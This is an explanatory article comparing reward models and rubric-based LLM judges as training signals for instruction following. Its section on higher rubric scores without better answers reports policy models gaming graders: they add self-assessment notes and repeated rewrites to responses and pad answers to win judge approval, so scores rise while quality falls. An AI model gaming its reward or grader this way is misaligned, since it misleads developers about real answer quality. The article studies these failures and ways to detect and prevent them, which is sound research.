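| Built on Tulu, different prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the first row, the reward models' benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the scores of the policy models trained with them differ by only 1.2. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy model that scored 60.2, slightly better than the 59.8 from the reward model that scored 68.5. The benchmark did identify the reward models with reversed labels, so it can be used to rule out bad reward models even if it can't rank decent ones.

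The last row shows the effect of lineage, the series of models a model descends from. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, but different teams then trained them on different data. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection, but when used to train the policy model, they improved it by only 0.4 to 2.3 points.

The clearest evidence comes from two reward models with the same training data and settings. The one built on Llama Instruct scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the one built on Tulu (72.6 against 68.0), but the policy model trained with it scored lower (54.5 against 60.4). The gap persisted in repeat runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, and four other benchmark scores were equally poor at predicting it.

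A mismatch in prompts lowered performance less. Two reward models were trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs, and the policy models trained with them scored 2.2 and 3.7 points below the best.

Malik and colleagues don't establish why lineage matters so much in training and so little in selection. One possibility is that selection only chooses among answers from the original policy model, whereas training can push the policy model towards any answers the reward model scores too highly. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own policy model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

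The experiment used only one policy model and only reward models with the same tokenizer as Tulu. Nobody has shown that lineage has the same effect on much larger models. The nine tests also measure general ability, so a reward model's skill at judging instruction following could matter more than these averages suggest.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

Accuracy measures only which of two answers scores higher, but training also depends on the size of the gap. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues, which found that how well RLHF works also depends on how much a reward model's scores vary across answers to the same prompt. If the scores are nearly equal, the policy model gets little extra reward for better answers.

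The drift penalty makes this concrete. Suppose the policy model is equally likely to write the shopping list without nuts and the one with walnuts. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of the better list become:

new odds = old odds × exp(score gap / β)

Here β is the strength of the drift penalty, which was 0.05 in most of the PPO runs. With a score gap of 0.2, the odds become about 55 to 1, so the policy model writes the nut-free list 98% of the time, compared with only 51% for a gap of 0.002. Both reward models rank the pair correctly, have the same accuracy, and would pick the same list in best-of-N.

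Some training methods rescale the scores within each group of answers, which removes this difference and also magnifies tiny gaps between scores, including those that are only noise.

A benchmark also uses a fixed set of answers. As training continues, the policy model produces answers that the benchmark doesn't contain, including more of whatever the reward model overrates. If no answer in the benchmark contains a false claim to have followed every instruction, the benchmark can't test whether such claims raise the reward model's scores.

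### Rubric grades as the reward

Developers can also skip the reward model's overall score and reward the policy model for meeting a rubric. Meta's method, which He and colleagues call Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), works in four steps with three copies of Llama 4 Maverick:

1. One copy, trained on expert rubrics, writes a rubric for each prompt. Training raised the F1 score for its overlap with expert rubrics from 0.639 to 0.790.
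2. The second copy is the policy model, which answers the prompt.
3. The third copy, the judge trained on expert verdicts, grades the answer on each criterion.
4. The answer earns a reward of 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise.

Mehta and colleagues used rubrics that experts wrote by hand. They trained Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on about 900 prompts from the ComplexConstraints training set, rewarding each answer by the share of criteria it met.

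The table shows each model's score before and after training, and which grader produced it.

| Training | Grader in training | Test | Grader of the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIFL | Trained Maverick judge | AdvancedIF | o3-mini | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| RIFL | Trained Maverick judge | MultiChallenge | o3-mini | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| RIFL | Trained Maverick judge | IFEval | Code | 89.9 | 90.0 |
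| ComplexConstraints | GPT-5-mini | Held-out prompts | Not stated | 57.9 | 73.4 |
| ComplexConstraints | GPT-5-mini | AdvancedIF | o3-mini | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| ComplexConstraints | GPT-5-mini | MultiChallenge | A separate LLM judge | 41.1 | 51.2 |

On AdvancedIF, both methods improved scores from a grader that was not used in training, so the policy models did more than learn what the training grader scores highly. The 15.5-point gain on the held-out prompts is harder to interpret. If GPT-5-mini graded those answers as well as the training answers, some of the gain could come from learning what GPT-5-mini scores highly.

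RIFL's other gains are small. The 2.9-point gain on MultiChallenge's 273 items amounts to about eight more correct answers. IFEval, the only test graded by code, left little room for improvement at 89.9.

The ComplexConstraints training prompts are all single-turn, yet some of the largest gains were on multi-turn conversations. On MultiChallenge's instruction retention items, where the model must keep following an instruction given at the start, Qwen3-4B rose from 23.6 to 45.7. Mehta and colleagues suggest that tracking 19 requirements in one prompt takes the same skill as tracking requirements that build up over several turns. They trained the model only once, so another run could give noticeably different figures. They also didn't train a comparison model on the same prompts with model-written rubrics, so the results don't show how much the experts' work contributed.

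#### All criteria or a share of them

The two teams chose opposite rewards. He and colleagues compared three designs on AdvancedIF.

| Reward | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

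The paper gives the last average as 55.7, but the three scores in that row average 52.8. The mixed reward therefore did slightly worse than the share of criteria, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that the mixed reward falls between the other two.

All-or-nothing scoring had the best average, partly because AdvancedIF uses it too. Scoring by the share of criteria met produced the best multi-turn score by eight points, but a single-turn score almost 11 points below the untrained model's. He and colleagues don't explain this, and such large differences in opposite directions make it risky to rely on the averages.

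Whether to reward only answers that meet every criterion or to reward the share of criteria met probably depends on how often the policy model can satisfy a whole rubric. Llama 4 Maverick did so on about half of AdvancedIF's prompts, so an all-or-nothing reward would often distinguish between its answers. Before training, Qwen3-4B met 57.9% of the individual criteria in ComplexConstraints. If its failures were independent, it would meet all 19 criteria of a typical rubric about once in 30,000 answers. Nearly every all-or-nothing reward would then be 0, leaving the model little to learn from. A reward based on the share of criteria met would still score an answer that meets 15 of the 19 higher than one that meets 10.

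### Higher rubric scores without better answers

A policy model can raise its reward by exploiting the grader. He and colleagues give an example from a run that used the untrained Maverick judge. The prompt asks for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation marks. The policy model writes the invitation and a count of its exclamation marks, then several full rewrites, each with a statement that it meets the limit, so a parent could not send the response to the other families.

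In another example, the user wants number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy model adds a note after each joke about which requirements the joke meets, then repeats all the jokes at the end.

To discourage this, the team added the criterion against self-evaluation described earlier and another that requires a complete answer, with no sentence cut off at the end. With these criteria, the policy model wrote five clean jokes. He et al. write that the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give only a few examples and don't report how often gaming occurred before and after. The trained judge's version of the party invitation is much cleaner than the rambling one, but it contains ten exclamation marks, which a line of code would have caught.

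Padding is a subtler way to gain reward. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical questions, using the same rubrics but a different LLM judge for each. They tested the trained models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics.

| Judge in training | HealthBench score | Average length (characters) | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
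|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a length penalty | 0.314 | 1,815 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, training more than doubled the length of the answers. A length penalty removed most of the extra text without lowering the score. The policy model trained with gpt-oss-120b scored below the untrained one because this test cut answers off at about 4,000 characters. When Liu and colleagues allowed answers eight times as long on a larger set of prompts, the trained model scored 0.322 and the untrained model 0.257. Whether that training helped therefore depends on whether the user wants to read such long answers.

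*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* still provides the strongest evidence that answers can get worse while their rubric score rises. In its experiment, the policy model's score on physicians' criteria fell by more than half. A policy model can game an LLM judge with a rubric just as it can game a reward model. A developer can watch for this by having people read a sample of answers from each stage of training and by tracking average answer length.

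### How much the choice of judge matters

Policy models trained with the five judges that Liu and colleagues compared scored from 0.296 to 0.339 on the full English part of HealthBench. The lowest score is about as far above the untrained model's 0.257 as it is below the highest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406.

The best judge for one subject wasn't always good for another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost the best judge for medicine but the worst for science. A developer who has tested a judge on one kind of task should test it again before using it on another.

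The paper's method, Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles (RaRE), uses two judges and treats doubtful ratings with more care. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the method reads the probability that the judge gives to each rating. It then does two things:

- It gives a confident judge more weight. The weight is 1 / (1 + variance), where the variance measures how widely the judge's probabilities spread across the ratings.
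- It drops an answer from training if the judges disagree too much. In the medical runs, the limit was a gap of 1.2 points.

Suppose the first judge gives a 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a 5. Its average rating is 4.1, its variance is 0.09, and its weight is 0.92. The second judge splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, so its average is 3, its variance is 1, and its weight is 0.5. The gap between the averages is 1.1, just small enough to keep the answer. The combined rating is (0.92 × 4.1 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.42, or about 3.7, compared with 3.55 for a plain average.

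| Judges in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Best single judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.339 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same two, dropping disputed answers | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same two, weighted and dropping disputed answers | 0.364 |

Dropping answers on which the two judges disagreed produced the improvement; adding a second judge didn't help by itself. Only about 5% of answers were dropped in the runs with Gemini and DeepSeek. A training run, unlike a benchmark, has enough answers that it can discard the disputed ones. However, Liu and colleagues warn that in some of the dropped cases, one judge may have correctly noticed a safety problem.

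GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader of HealthBench, but the full method still came first when the team regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company. The choice of disagreement limit is a bigger worry. On the 1,000-prompt subset, training with a limit of 1.2 points gave a score of 0.330, while a limit of 1.4 gave 0.273, lower than the 0.314 from dropping nothing. Such a small change shouldn't matter so much, so some of the difference is probably variation between training runs. The team also chose the limit on prompts from the same benchmark it used for the final test.

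The science results are a better check, because the team chose the limit on separate questions and trained each model five times. There, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which isn't a significant difference. Neither experiment involved instruction following.

### Finding criteria with unstable verdicts

A single judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. *RAR²* (Reliability-Aware Rubrics as Rewards, 2026) looks for criteria on which this happens. The policy model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the judge grades each answer several times on every criterion. The policy model can learn from a criterion if the verdicts differ between answers but stay the same when the judge repeats them. If the verdicts change when the judge regrades the same answer, apparent differences between answers may be noise.

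The method estimates φ, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer. It is 1 when the judge always repeats its verdict and the answers differ, and 0 when two verdicts on one answer agree no more often than verdicts on different answers. The reliability of an average of K verdicts is then:

ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

Suppose the criterion is "Is the shopping list cheerful?", the judge gives five verdicts on each list, and φ is 0.2. Reliability is (5 × 0.2) / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or 0.56. So 56% of the variance in the lists' average verdicts comes from real differences in how the judge tends to rate them, and 44% is noise. With a single verdict per list, reliability would be 0.2. If φ were 0.1, five verdicts would give a reliability of 0.36.

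The method keeps a criterion if ρ is sufficiently likely to be at least one half. It uses a probability instead of a single estimate because φ is hard to estimate precisely from only 16 answers. It also keeps criteria when there is too little evidence to decide, and developers can protect any criterion they consider essential, as the operator of the cooking assistant might do for one about nuts.

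*RAR²* reports tests on medical, legal, financial and other professional tasks, each with three training runs. Removing unreliable criteria raised Qwen3-4B's average from 30.6% with ordinary rubric rewards to 33.7%, and that of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 43.9% to 47.5%. The ordinary method also averaged repeated verdicts, so extra grading does not explain the gain. More than 40% of the criteria had unstable verdicts during training on HealthBench.

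Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. When the judge always chose its most likely next word, its verdicts became more consistent, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. A judge that always counts coconut as a nut would pass a consistency check, and only a comparison with human verdicts would reveal the mistake.
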